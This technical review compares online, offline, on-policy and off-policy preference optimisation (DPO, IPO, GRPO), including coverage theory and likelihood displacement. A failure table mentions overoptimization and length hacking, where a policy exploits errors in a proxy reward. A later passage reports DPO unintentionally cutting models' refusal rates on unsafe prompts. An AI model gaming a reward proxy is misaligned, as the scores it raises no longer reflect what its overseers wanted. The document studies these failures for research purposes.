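*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) defines online and offline, but not on-policy and off-policy. In its offline setting, a fixed policy typically generates the data. In its online setting, new data can come from the current policy. The paper counts IPO-MD as online, although IPO-MD samples from a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference model. This mixture multiplies powers of the two models' probabilities for each response, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if there are two possible responses, and the first has probability 90% under the policy and 50% under the reference model, an equal mixture gives it 75%. IPO-MD is therefore online but not on-policy, even when the policy hasn't been updated since sampling.

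Guo and colleagues define online methods more strictly, requiring that the current policy write the responses and that a judge assess them on the fly. This makes every online run on-policy, yet in the same appendix they allow for online methods that mix new data with old and are therefore off-policy. They also count data from previous versions of the policy as off-policy. By that rule, iterative DPO goes off-policy after the first update of each round, but they mark it as on-policy in their comparison of methods.

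Gao and colleagues define a run as online if responses are judged in real time. On this definition, a run becomes online if a reward model scores stored responses during training instead of the day before. With a fixed reward model, the scores and the trained model would be the same either way. The time of judgement matters by itself only if the judge changes during training, as when the policy judges its own responses or a team retrains the reward model. Gao and colleagues also report that some researchers call RLHF offline if its reward model is fixed, because a fixed model can't always reflect the environment it stands in for. They set this objection aside for simplicity.

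*BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats on-policy training as a special case of online training. A method is online if it trains on data from intermediate versions of the policy, and on-policy only if that data always comes from the current version. The paper classifies runs by how often they collect new preference data. Collecting once is offline, collecting more than once is online, and collecting at every step is on-policy.

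In *P2-DPO*, a paper on models that answer questions about images, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) define on-policy very differently. They call a response on-policy if the reference model gives it a "non-trivial probability", meaning one above some small constant. This definition doesn't depend on the current policy, so a response that is on-policy at the start of training stays on-policy throughout.

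The threshold is also hard to apply to whole responses, because long texts are nearly always improbable as wholes. In the worked example for DPO, the chosen response had a log-probability of −42 under the reference model, which is a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. That would fall below any ordinary threshold, even if the reference model had just written the response. The geometric mean probability per token would be more useful, and would be about 12% if the response had 20 tokens.

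Zhang and colleagues call their training pairs on-policy "by definition" because the model wrote them. But the model wrote some of the preferred responses after seeing an enlarged crop of the image, and some of the rejected ones after seeing a damaged version. Only a test can show whether it would write the same text for the original image.

They also argue that DPO can't learn from a preferred response that the reference model would almost never write, because the response's score would go to infinity and the pair's weight to zero. But every score is 0 at the start of training, however improbable the response, so the pair starts with the same weight as every other pair, 0.5.

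The table applies the five definitions to two of the runs above.

| Definition | Pairs sampled once from the starting model, after 50 updates | GRPO with delayed sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Calandriello and colleagues | Offline | Online |
| Guo and colleagues | Offline, off-policy | Neither online nor offline, off-policy |
| Gao and colleagues | Offline, off-policy | Online, off-policy |
| Xu, Li and colleagues | Offline, off-policy | Online, off-policy |
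| Zhang and colleagues | On-policy | On-policy if the reference model finds the responses likely enough |

Hu and colleagues treat online/offline and on-policy/off-policy as the same distinction. In their definitions, online learning uses samples from the current policy, and offline learning uses fixed samples from the reference model. Neither definition covers a public dataset of responses from other models.

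A single method can get three different labels. In self-rewarding training, the policy writes responses, judges them and learns from those judgments with iterative DPO. Guo and colleagues describe its feedback as online, Lanchantin and colleagues call the method semi-online, and *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) calls its responses a "generated offline dataset".

"Offline DPO" is ambiguous too. In Guo and colleagues' experiments it means DPO on preferences collected in advance, and in Lanchantin and colleagues' it means DPO on responses from the starting model. Guo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of distribution shift. An initial shift exists if the model that wrote the data differs from the starting policy, and a gradual shift builds up as training changes the policy. Sampling from the starting model removes the initial shift but leaves the gradual one. Fine-tuning the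 starting model on the dataset's responses before DPO also reduces the initial shift. A comparison of online DPO with Lanchantin and colleagues' offline DPO therefore measures the harm from the gradual shift alone, while the same comparison on a public dataset usually measures the harm from both.

### Measuring how far off-policy a run is

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the theory behind policy-gradient methods assumes exactly on-policy responses, while engineers build asynchronous systems assuming that nearly on-policy responses are good enough. Opinions differ on how close to on-policy the responses must be. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) reports stable training with on-policy losses when the generator receives new parameters every one to four steps. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) describes GRPO runs that keep responses for up to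 10 versions of the policy, and *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes lags of up to 128 steps.

The labels "online" and "offline" don't capture most of this variation. One of Xu, Li and colleagues' tasks takes 150 updates. If they collect preferences once, only the first update is on-policy, and the responses are 74.5 updates old on average. If they collect twice, at equal intervals, two updates are on-policy and the average age is 37. The second collection changes the label from offline to online, although 148 of the 150 updates still use old responses.

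The number of **updates since sampling** is the easiest measure to obtain, because any training log can record it. It is hard to compare between runs, since updates differ in size. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and Xu, Li and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁵, so ten updates in one study may change a policy far more than ten in the other. The number can also vary within a single response. The training system in *LlamaRL* (2025) interrupts long responses and resumes them in a later iteration, so the beginning and end may come from different versions of the policy.

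An age of zero doesn't guarantee an exact match either. Guo and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.9, which makes likely tokens slightly more likely. If the policy gives one token a probability of 80% and the only alternative 20%, sampling at 0.9 picks the first token 82% of the time. *Soft Policy Optimization* reserves "on-policy" for samples from the latest policy at a temperature of 1, so by its standard Guo and colleagues' online DPO is slightly off-policy.

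**Likelihood under the current policy.** Guo and colleagues used GPT-2 Large as the policy and found that it assigned clearly lower log-probability to summaries by another model, PaLM 2 S, than to its own. This measure works on any dataset, even when nobody knows which model wrote it. However, total log-probability falls with length, so long responses look off-policy unless one averages over tokens. A high value doesn't prove that a dataset is on-policy, because a dataset containing only the policy's most likely answer to each prompt would score higher than the policy's ordinary samples.

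**KL divergence.** The KL divergence between the model that wrote the responses and the current policy can be estimated if the run stored each response's log-probability under the model that wrote it. The estimate is the average, over many responses, of that log-probability minus the log-probability under the current policy. Suppose the reference model wrote both responses in the worked example. The differences are −42 + 40 = −2 for the chosen response and −44 + 45 = 1 for the rejected one, so the average is −0.5. A KL divergence can't be negative, which shows why the estimate needs many responses. For public datasets, the original model's probabilities are often unavailable.

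**Probability ratios.** Dividing a response's probability under the current policy by its probability under the model that wrote it gives a weight, which is 1 if the two models agree. PPO computes such a ratio for every token and clips it, and *COPC* (2026) treats the token ratio as the measure of mismatch between the two policies. In the worked example, the weights for whole responses are $e^{2}\approx 7.4$ and $e^{-1}\approx 0.37$. The effective sample size summarizes how unequal such weights are:

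$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

When the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the actual number of responses. Here it is 1.1, so the two weighted responses count for little more than one. Huang and colleagues found that a collapse in effective sample size reliably predicted noisier gradients on mathematics, reasoning and tool-use tasks, and their training method lowers the learning rate when this happens. Of the measures here, effective sample size is the most closely tied to a practical problem. It matters mainly for methods that use the weights, such as PPO and GRPO, and less for DPO, whose loss doesn't contain them.

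### What goes wrong when the pairs are synonyms

DPO on stored pairs can fail to stop a policy from giving answers that nobody has judged, as in Xu, Fu and colleagues' toy example. A reader who confuses "off-policy" with "offline" would expect GRPO with delayed sampling to have the same problem, since it is also off-policy.

That conclusion is false. Suppose responses reach the trainer 10 updates late, and at update 200 the policy starts to produce a new kind of bad answer. The judge soon evaluates samples of it, and they begin to affect training at about update 210. In an offline run, those samples would never affect training, however many updates followed. A shorter delay or a correction with probability ratios can reduce the harm from stale responses, but reweighting a fixed dataset cannot supply a judgement on a response that it doesn't contain.

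## What fresh responses change in the trained model

Online runs usually produce better models than offline runs, but the two differ in several ways at once. Fresh responses can be more varied than a stored dataset, they improve along with the policy, and a separate model usually judges them. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested these and other explanations for the gap one at a time in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*.

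### Same loss, same labels, different responses

The main experiments all used IPO's loss. They started from four public datasets of preference pairs, covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat (Chat Arena). As in the GPO experiments, a preference model with 11 billion parameters, here called the golden model, relabelled all the pairs and stood in for human judgement.

The offline runs trained a policy directly on the relabelled pairs. The online runs first trained a smaller preference model, the proxy, on the same pairs, then used it to judge the current policy's responses. All the information about which responses were good therefore came from the same labels in both kinds of run. The policy and the proxy each had 770 million parameters.

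The golden model scored each policy by comparing its responses with those of a fixed baseline on 2,048 prompts. Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model. Offline training had more chances to do well, because its results came from a search over learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths of up to 20,000 updates. Online training used a single setting, with 4,000 updates, that earlier work had tuned on summarization.

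In both kinds of run, the win rate first rose with the KL divergence and then fell. The online runs peaked higher on all four tasks and generally did better at the same KL divergence. Their lead was larger on summarization and helpfulness than on the other two tasks.

### Five explanations

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more responses | Train offline on all the online run's pairs, in random order | Little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chat Arena |
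| The stored responses are too poor | Train offline on responses from the final online policy | Barely better than the starting model |
| The offline policy is a worse classifier of pairs than the proxy | Compare classification accuracy with win rate | The proxy is more accurate, but a policy's accuracy doesn't predict its win rate |
| Contrastive losses such as IPO's cause the gap | Imitate the winner of each pair instead | The gap remains, except on Chat Arena |
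| The policy is too small | Use policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrows slowly |

In the coverage test, the shuffled run trained on the same responses and judgements as the online run, and only the order differed. Its first updates could use responses that the online policy wrote near the end of training, which the starting model would almost never write.

Coverage explained more in two other cases. When models were trained only to imitate the preferred response in each pair, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. With IPO's loss, the best results from shuffled data got closer to the online results on two of three tasks as the policies grew to 11 billion parameters. The order of the data may therefore matter less for models larger than these, which were small by 2024 standards.

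IPO's optimal policy isn't guaranteed to improve on the policy that generated its training data, although Tang and colleagues expected it to and were therefore surprised by the data-quality result. The optimal policy maximizes its win rate against the data policy minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the starting model. Copying the data policy would score $0.5-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, where KL is the data policy's divergence from the starting model, so the optimum scores at least that much. At $\beta=0.1$, this lower bound is zero or negative if the data policy's KL divergence is 5 or more, so the theory doesn't rule out an optimum that nearly always loses to the data policy.

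### Better classifiers, worse generators

Tang and colleagues also used each policy's implicit reward to classify preference pairs. On the dataset's own pairs, the offline policies reached an accuracy of 60% to 70%, while the online policies stayed slightly below 50%, no better than guessing. Yet the online policies wrote better responses. Even among the offline policies, higher accuracy was only weakly related to a higher win rate.

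The online loss trains the policy only to separate two responses that it currently generates. Once the policy makes some progress, it generates different responses, so it is never trained to classify a fixed set of pairs. An offline policy can keep getting better at classifying the same pairs even if it would never generate either response.

The dataset's winning responses became less likely during training in every kind of run, with the largest drop in the offline runs. The offline policies classified well by making the losing responses even less likely than the winners. Much of the lost probability must have gone to responses outside the dataset, which no judge had seen.

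A team that selects checkpoints from offline training by their accuracy on held-out preference pairs could therefore pick one that generates poor responses. Judging responses generated by each checkpoint is safer.

None of the policies, including the online ones, could classify pairs of its own responses reliably better than chance. Under Bradley-Terry preferences, the optimal policy would classify them perfectly. The policies were probably all far from optimal, so theorems about optimal policies may be of little use for understanding them.

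### Where the good responses lie

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that whether fresh responses help depends on how likely the best responses are under the starting model. They studied toy problems with a few possible responses, artificial language tasks and full-scale preference datasets.

| Situation | What helps |
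|---|---|
| The starting model already writes high-reward responses often | Offline imitation of good responses can be enough |
| High-reward responses are unlikely under the starting model | On-policy sampling |
| They are unlikely, and the preference data are also far from what the starting model writes | On-policy sampling together with a negative gradient |

A loss has a negative gradient if it pushes down the probability of some responses, as DPO and PPO do but imitation of chosen responses doesn't. Tajwar and colleagues found that on-policy sampling and a negative gradient each help, and that combining them helps more. Imitation pushes up the probability of all good responses at once, which is slow. Losses with a negative gradient, and reinforcement learning on fresh responses, can quickly move probability onto a few good ones.

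Fresh responses help in the second situation because the policy can move toward the best answers in steps. Suppose the starting model writes answers that average 100 words, with a standard deviation of 25, and the best answers have at least 200. If lengths are normally distributed, only about one answer in 32,000 is that long, so a stored sample of ordinary size would contain none. If the judge prefers longer answers and training raises the average to 150 words, about one answer in 44 reaches 200 words, and the judge can reward those answers directly.

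A team could use this condition to predict whether online training is worthwhile, but the condition is hard to check. The team can sample from the starting model and judge the results, but that doesn't reveal better responses the model rarely generates. If good answers from people or another model are available, the team can measure the probability the starting model assigns to them.

Training responses need to be both good and close enough to the starting model. Tang and colleagues trained offline on pairs with one response from the starting model and one from the online policy after 800 updates. These pairs worked better than pairs with one response from the online policy at 800 updates and one at 4,000, although both datasets combined a weaker policy with a stronger one. The original pairs were also hard to improve on. The starting model had trained on both responses in every original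 pair, so it already gave them high probability. The gap in the main experiments therefore came mostly from changes to the policy during training, not from an initial mismatch with the data.

On-policy sampling is limited too, because a judge can't reward a response that the policy never writes. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) address this in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* by applying a DPO loss to both stored and newly judged pairs and adding a term that pushes the policy away from responses it already produces. They prove that the combination can need fewer samples than purely offline or purely online training.

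### The coverage theorem

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) define coverage precisely in *The Importance of Online Data*. They assume that the reference model wrote the stored responses, that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that rewards are bounded. They measure coverage by the ratio of a response's probability under a policy to its probability under the reference model.

**Global coverage** means this ratio stays below some constant $C$ for every response and every possible policy. **Partial coverage** requires such a bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

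The ratio matters because it converts errors on the data into errors on the policy's own responses. If $e(y)$ is the size of the error in a response's estimated reward, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[e(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,e(y)\right]\le C\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e(y)]$$

With an average error of 0.01 on the data and $C=10$, the average error on the policy's responses is at most 0.1.

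For ordinary text, the global constant is far too large to be useful. In the worked example for DPO, the reference model assigned one response a log-probability of −42. Some policy could produce that response every time, so $C$ would have to be at least $e^{42}$, or about $1.7\times10^{18}$.

Song and colleagues prove that offline contrastive methods such as DPO need global coverage to guarantee reaching the optimal policy, while online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage. RLHF's KL penalty acts on the policy's own responses, so it can keep the policy in the region where partial coverage applies. DPO's loss can't do this, and a DPO policy's KL divergence from the reference policy can even become infinite, although DPO is derived from an objective that penalizes that divergence.

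Partial coverage isn't always a strong guarantee either. Even with a KL divergence of 1, a policy can make a response over 22,000 times as likely as before, raising its probability to 10%. The theorem is useful only if the constant for nearby policies is reasonably small.

An invented example shows how DPO can make an unseen response more likely. The reference model gives responses A and B a probability of 49.95% each and C 0.1%. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and −3, and $\beta$ is 1. A dataset of 100 pairs contains 200 responses, so there is an 82% chance that none of them is C. In that case, the judges compare only A and B, and they prefer A 73% of the time. DPO's loss is lowest when A is $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely as B.

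The loss doesn't contain C, but the network's parameters affect the probabilities of all three responses. Suppose A sounds slightly more confident than B, C exceeds B in confidence by eight times as much, and training can only make the policy more or less confident overall. Then every update that multiplies A's probability relative to B's by $e$ also multiplies C's probability relative to B's by $e^8$.

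| Policy | A | B | C | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49.95% | 49.95% | 0.1% | 0 |
| DPO, at its minimum | 28% | 10% | 62% | 3.6 |
| RLHF, with a reward model that gives C a reward of 2 | 58% | 40% | 1.5% | 0.04 |

DPO fits the judges' preferences perfectly but ends up writing C, the worst response, most of the time. The reward model in the last row is also badly wrong about C, but the KL penalty keeps the trained model from writing it often. Online DPO would correct the mistake differently, because once C made up 5% of the model's responses, it would appear in about one new pair in ten and usually lose.

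The example doesn't need unanimous labels. Song and colleagues criticize earlier counterexamples for assuming unanimous labels, because such labels imply infinite rewards. They also point out that the same kind of extrapolation can be useful. If C had been excellent, DPO would have learned to produce it even though it wasn't in the training data.

The theorem is compatible with Tang and colleagues' finding that coverage can't explain the gap, because their shuffled dataset covered only the responses that the online policy had produced. A policy that trains on the same pairs in another order can drift towards other responses, which global coverage would also have to include.

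Song and colleagues used their result to design HyPO, which trains on stored pairs with DPO's loss and adds a KL penalty estimated from fresh responses that nobody judges. HyPO beat DPO on summarization, in both win rate and KL divergence, and on general chat. Fresh responses can therefore help even when they are used only to estimate how far the policy has moved.

### A different optimum for IPO

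Fresh responses can also change what a loss is aiming for. Offline IPO's optimal policy reweights the reference model by each response's win rate against the stored responses. Calandriello and colleagues show what happens when the current policy generates both responses. If $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the stored responses and $p$ is a win rate, the two solutions are

$$\text{offline: } \pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{p(y\succ\mu)/\tau}\qquad\text{online: } \pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{p(y\succ\pi)/\tau}$$

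In the online solution, the policy appears on both sides of the equation, so each response's weight depends on how it compares with the policy's own responses. The solution is a Nash equilibrium of a game like SPPO's, but with a KL penalty on each policy. Online IPO's average update is also the same as the update from self-play in this game.

The earlier three-response example shows the difference. Judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 55% and B to C 90%. With a uniform reference model and $\tau=0.1$, the solutions are:

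| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline IPO, equal shares of A, B and C in the data | 36% | 59% | 5% |
| Online IPO | 59% | 32% | 9% |

The online policy rarely generates C, so B loses most of the advantage it had from beating C, and A ranks first. But the practical benefit is small, because in a direct comparison the online policy's response would be preferred only 51% of the time.

Switching from offline to online data need not change DPO's solution. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the average gradient at the RLHF solution is zero for both offline and online DPO. IPO's solution can change even under that assumption, so the effect of training online rather than offline depends on the loss.

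This affects how to read Tang and colleagues' IPO experiments, because their fixed baseline was a policy trained online. It probably resembled the opponent that online IPO learns to beat more than the one offline IPO learns to beat. But the shift in the target can't explain the whole gap between online and offline training, which also appeared on two of the three tasks when the model was trained to imitate the winner of each pair.

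### Response source in two 2026 studies

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, changed only the source of the responses. They first trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, with DPO on prompts in seven European languages. The model generated 64 responses per prompt, and a separate reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and a response scoring about two standard deviations below average became the rejected one. The researchers then repeated the experiment with responses from a smaller model, aya-3B.

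The table shows the change in EuroLLM-9B's benchmark score, in points, as a simple average over the seven languages. It covers the runs trained on all the languages together.

| Training | Own responses | aya-3B's responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Imitating the response with the highest reward | 0.0 | −6.8 |

With DPO, the model's own responses did better in five languages and worse in two, and no difference was larger than 1.2 points. Zhang and colleagues call the contrast sharp and attribute the gap to on-policy data rather than data quality. Their results don't support that conclusion well, because the difference is small and data quality changed too. The other responses came from aya-3B, a weaker model, and got lower rewards. They also sampled aya-3B at a temperature of 0.1 and EuroLLM-9B at 0.7, which affects how much the responses vary. The source of the responses mattered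 far more for imitation, probably because the model learned to copy a weaker one.

They also compared offline with online DPO on Danish. The offline run improved the score by about 0.6 points, while the online run stayed within 0.2 points of where it started. They think online training may have amplified the reward model's biases, but they describe the result as suggestive. The online run had only 16 responses per prompt to choose from, so its best responses were probably weaker. The offline run was also short, at about 313 updates (one pass through 20,000 prompts in batches of 64), so the stored responses had little time to become outdated.

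Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *OffSeeker* for offline training where fresh responses are expensive. They train research agents, which answer questions by searching the web and reading pages over many steps. In their test, 50 updates with GRPO cost about $350 in search fees, and each update took 20 to 30 minutes. They instead fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 33,000 stored search sessions, had it generate new ones, and trained it with DPO on 21,000 pairs of better and worse sessions. DPO raised its scores on six benchmarks by 1.0 to 3.9 points.

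The pairs came from the model that DPO started from, so this run was offline but began on-policy. It therefore provides little evidence about offline training on other models' responses. Someone also still has to pay for the searches used to generate the sessions. At the paper's price of $1 per 1,000 searches and its average of 11.2 tool calls per task, 33,000 sessions would cost up to about $370, but other teams can reuse them.

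The study also doesn't rule out a benefit from online training. WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size that was trained online, scores higher on three of the six benchmarks and lower on the other three. The same table has stronger evidence for online training, which raised the scores of WebSailor-v2, a larger agent, by 6.7 to 15.8 points on the four benchmarks with before-and-after scores. The agents differ in size and data, so these results don't measure the advantage of online training. A proper test would start from Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuned model and compare their DPO run with a full online run.

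### Online or on-policy?

Tang and colleagues also trained a new policy on the online run's saved pairs, in their original order. It had the same starting point and settings, so it went through almost exactly the same updates and reached similar performance. This replay was offline, because the dataset was complete before it began, but every response matched the current policy, which makes it an exception to the rule that training on a fixed dataset can't stay on-policy. The replay has no practical use, since it requires doing the online run first, but it shows that generating and judging responses live adds nothing by itself when the judge is fixed.

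Responses don't have to match the current policy exactly. When Tang and colleagues shuffled the saved pairs slightly, performance at a given KL divergence stayed the same, and it dropped clearly only with more shuffling. Lanchantin and colleagues compared offline, semi-online and fully online DPO on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. Fully online DPO did much better than offline DPO. Semi-online DPO came close to fully online DPO, although most of its responses came from slightly older versions of the policy.

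Most of the gap therefore seems to come from training on approximately on-policy responses, and exact on-policy sampling adds little. Online training matters mainly because it is the only practical way to keep responses recent throughout a long run. No study has measured what percentage of the gap each factor explains, and the percentages probably vary. In Tang and colleagues' results, coverage explains more of the gap for larger policies and for imitation losses. In a short run on the starting model's own responses, there may be hardly any gap.

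Once the responses are fresh, the choice of algorithm may matter less. Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well. A scheme that puts DPO in one group and GRPO in another would place online DPO with offline DPO, even though its performance is much closer to GRPO's.

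## Which failures the groupings predict

Two methods with equal benchmark scores can still fail in different ways, so an axis that says little about scores might be useful for predicting failures. Raheja and Pochhi make the most explicit attempt at this. Their survey lists a cause and a remedy for each failure:

| Failure | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overoptimization | Errors in the proxy reward | Early stopping, KL penalty |
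| Length hacking | Bias in the reward model | Length normalization |
| Mode collapse | Weak regularization | Stronger KL penalty |
| Preference collapse | No regularization | PM-RLHF, a modified form of RLHF |
| Likelihood displacement | Asymmetry in DPO's gradient | IPO, regularization |
| Distribution shift | Limits of offline data | Online or hybrid training |

Overoptimization means that continued training improves the quantity being optimized while the answers get worse. Likelihood displacement means that the chosen responses become less probable even though the loss falls.

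### Whether a KL penalty causes collapse

The survey's introduction and its later theorem are inconsistent about collapse. The table shows that this isn't just because they describe different phenomena, since it attributes "mode collapse" to weak regularization, while the introduction attributes it to a KL penalty that is too strong.

Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 1 and 0. The formula for the optimal policy gives the better one a probability of 52% at $\beta=10$, 73% at $\beta=1$ and 99.995% at $\beta=0.1$. A stronger penalty (higher $\beta$) moves the optimal policy towards the reference model, so it can preserve a lack of variety that was already there but can't create one. Raising $\beta$ is therefore the right response to a collapsed model, as listed in the table.

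The introduction may instead have meant that reverse KL is what researchers call "mode-seeking", which means that a policy too simple to match a varied target tends to fit one peak and miss the rest. This depends on the direction of the divergence, not on the size of $\beta$.

### Two explanations of likelihood displacement

The introduction attributes displacement to offline data, while the table attributes it to DPO's gradient. The slopes of DPO's loss with respect to the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities are always equal in size and opposite in sign. The survey is therefore wrong that the loss is steeper for the rejected response whenever the chosen response is more probable.

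*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) differentiates with respect to probabilities instead, which does produce an asymmetry. The slope for the rejected response is larger by a factor of $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, which is $e^5\approx 148$ in the worked example for DPO. But training changes the network's parameters, and this factor cancels when the chain rule converts the slopes into parameter gradients. The ratio of slopes is also the same for every loss that depends only on the margin, including IPO, which the survey recommends as a remedy.

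DPO can shift probability towards responses outside its preference data, which is the behaviour Yan and colleagues wanted to explain. They trained a small network with DPO on four prompts and ten responses, two of which appeared in no preference pair. The chosen responses first became more likely and then less likely, as probability moved to those two. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) also reports a shift towards responses outside the data.

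Displacement depends on shared parameters as well as the loss. If each response had its own independent parameter, every update that widened a pair's margin would make the chosen response more likely. In a real network, responses share parameters, so making one response less likely can also make another less likely.

### Similar pairs

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, worked out when this happens. Their theory covers any convex, differentiable function of the difference between the two log-probabilities, and extends with small changes to SLiC and the rest of GPO. For one-token responses, the outcome depends on each token's vector of output weights. Training moves the model's internal state along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two vectors are similar, they mostly cancel, and the remaining direction may favour a third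 token.

A made-up one-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose the weights are −3 for "Never", −2 for "No" and +2 for "Yes", and training can change only the internal state that multiplies them. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves that state in the positive direction, because −2 − (−3) = 1, while training it to prefer "No" to "Yes" moves the state in the negative direction, because −2 − 2 = −4. The table compares the two cases at the same margin of 0.1, with $\beta=0.1$.

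| | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| After preferring "No" to "Never" | 24% | 1% | 75% |
| After preferring "No" to "Yes" | 85% | 13% | 2% |

DPO's loss falls from 0.69 to 0.64 in both cases. The pair with similar meanings turns a model that usually disagrees into one that usually agrees.

Razin and colleagues observed this when they trained three real models, each on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became more likely. Displacement is harmful only if the responses that gain probability are worse, so the largest drop was harmless. It occurred when Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No". The probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it moved to other spellings, such as "yes".

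For longer responses, the researchers derived a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w,y_l)=H(y_w)\cdot H(y_l)-\|H(y_w)\|^2$$

Here $H(y)$ is the sum of the model's internal vectors just before each token of $y$. If $H(y_w)=(3,1)$ and $H(y_l)=(4,1)$, the score is 13 − 10 = 3. If $H(y_l)=(1,2)$ instead, the score is 5 − 10 = −5. A higher score predicts more displacement. Because $H$ is a sum, the score also tends to be high when the rejected response is longer.

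### Whether the loss or the data predicts displacement

To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, took five groups of 512 pairs ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a separate model on each group with DPO. The chosen responses lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores and gained log-probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, was an earlier candidate for explaining displacement, but it didn't predict the result. Training with IPO showed a similar pattern.

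Within the margin-based family, the data are therefore a better predictor than the loss. Changing the pairs under DPO's loss reversed the effect, but switching from DPO to IPO didn't remove it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several research groups blame similar pairs but measure similarity differently. A team therefore can't just check whether its pairs look similar. The CHES score also depends on the model, so a dataset that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

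An experiment by Razin and colleagues also tested the offline explanation, although that wasn't its purpose. They had two instruction-tuned models each write two responses to unsafe prompts, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one. DPO on these pairs lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%, even though the training was meant only to make them refuse.

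The pairs that caused displacement came from the starting models. A second dataset, with responses from a range of other models, caused none. If a mismatch between the data and the model were the main cause, the second dataset should have caused the displacement instead. Sampling both responses from one model can make displacement worse because they are often alike.

Fresh sampling may still make the failure less severe. Yan and colleagues found that DPO was less affected when the pairs came from the policy. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the winning responses lost probability in both online and offline runs, but they lost less in the online ones.

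### Anchoring the chosen response

One remedy is to remove the pairs that cause the problem. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores prevented the fall in refusal rates. Adding a supervised term that trains the model to imitate the chosen response also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

Other remedies change the loss so that it restrains the chosen response's own likelihood, as Cal-DPO does with a separate target for each score:

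- *ACPO* (2026) uses an asymmetric constraint for models that take images and text. Under DPO, the chosen score rose briefly and then fell steadily. Under ACPO it stayed fairly steady, and most of the change fell on the rejected score.
- *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes much of the displacement to a few very unlikely tokens. In a 20-token response, one token falling from 10% to 0.01% lowers the total log-probability by 6.9, as much as every token losing 29% of its probability. Adding a regularization term that targets such tokens kept the chosen responses' likelihood about constant under DPO.
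- Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, change the divergence from the reference model.

Pipano and colleagues prove that f-DPO's loss fits the usual problem and one that penalizes only responses in the dataset equally well. In the second problem, if some unseen response has at least as high a reward as those in the dataset, then at the optimum every response in the dataset has a probability ratio $u$ no greater than the value that minimizes the penalty function $\varphi(u)$. For DPO's $u\log u$, that value is $1/e$, or about 37% of the reference probability.

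They therefore recommend functions whose lowest point is at 1 or above, such as $\tfrac12(\log u)^2$, which gives the SquaredPO method. This condition is necessary to prevent displacement in this problem, but they haven't shown that it is sufficient.

In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries with SquaredPO, DPO and χPO, an earlier method of the same kind. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those of the starting model, giving these win rates in percent:

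| Method | Lowest point of $\varphi$ | After 1 epoch | After 2 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.37 | 51.8 | 45.0 | 34.7 |
| χPO | 0.57 | 51.2 | 48.9 | 48.3 |
| SquaredPO | 1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 51.0 |

The order after four epochs matches the order of the lowest points. SquaredPO also reduced displacement but did not eliminate it. Under DPO, 99.6% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in every later epoch, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

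But a model that never changed would score 50%, so SquaredPO avoided damage without clearly improving the summaries. The methods also used settings chosen for DPO, including $\beta=0.01$, and the same $\beta$ restrains each method very differently. Suppose the chosen response's probability hasn't changed and the rejected one's has fallen to 0.5% of its reference value. The margin is then 10.6 for SquaredPO, which gives the pair almost no further weight, but only 0.05 for DPO, which still gives it nearly full weight. DPO might have performed better with a larger $\beta$.

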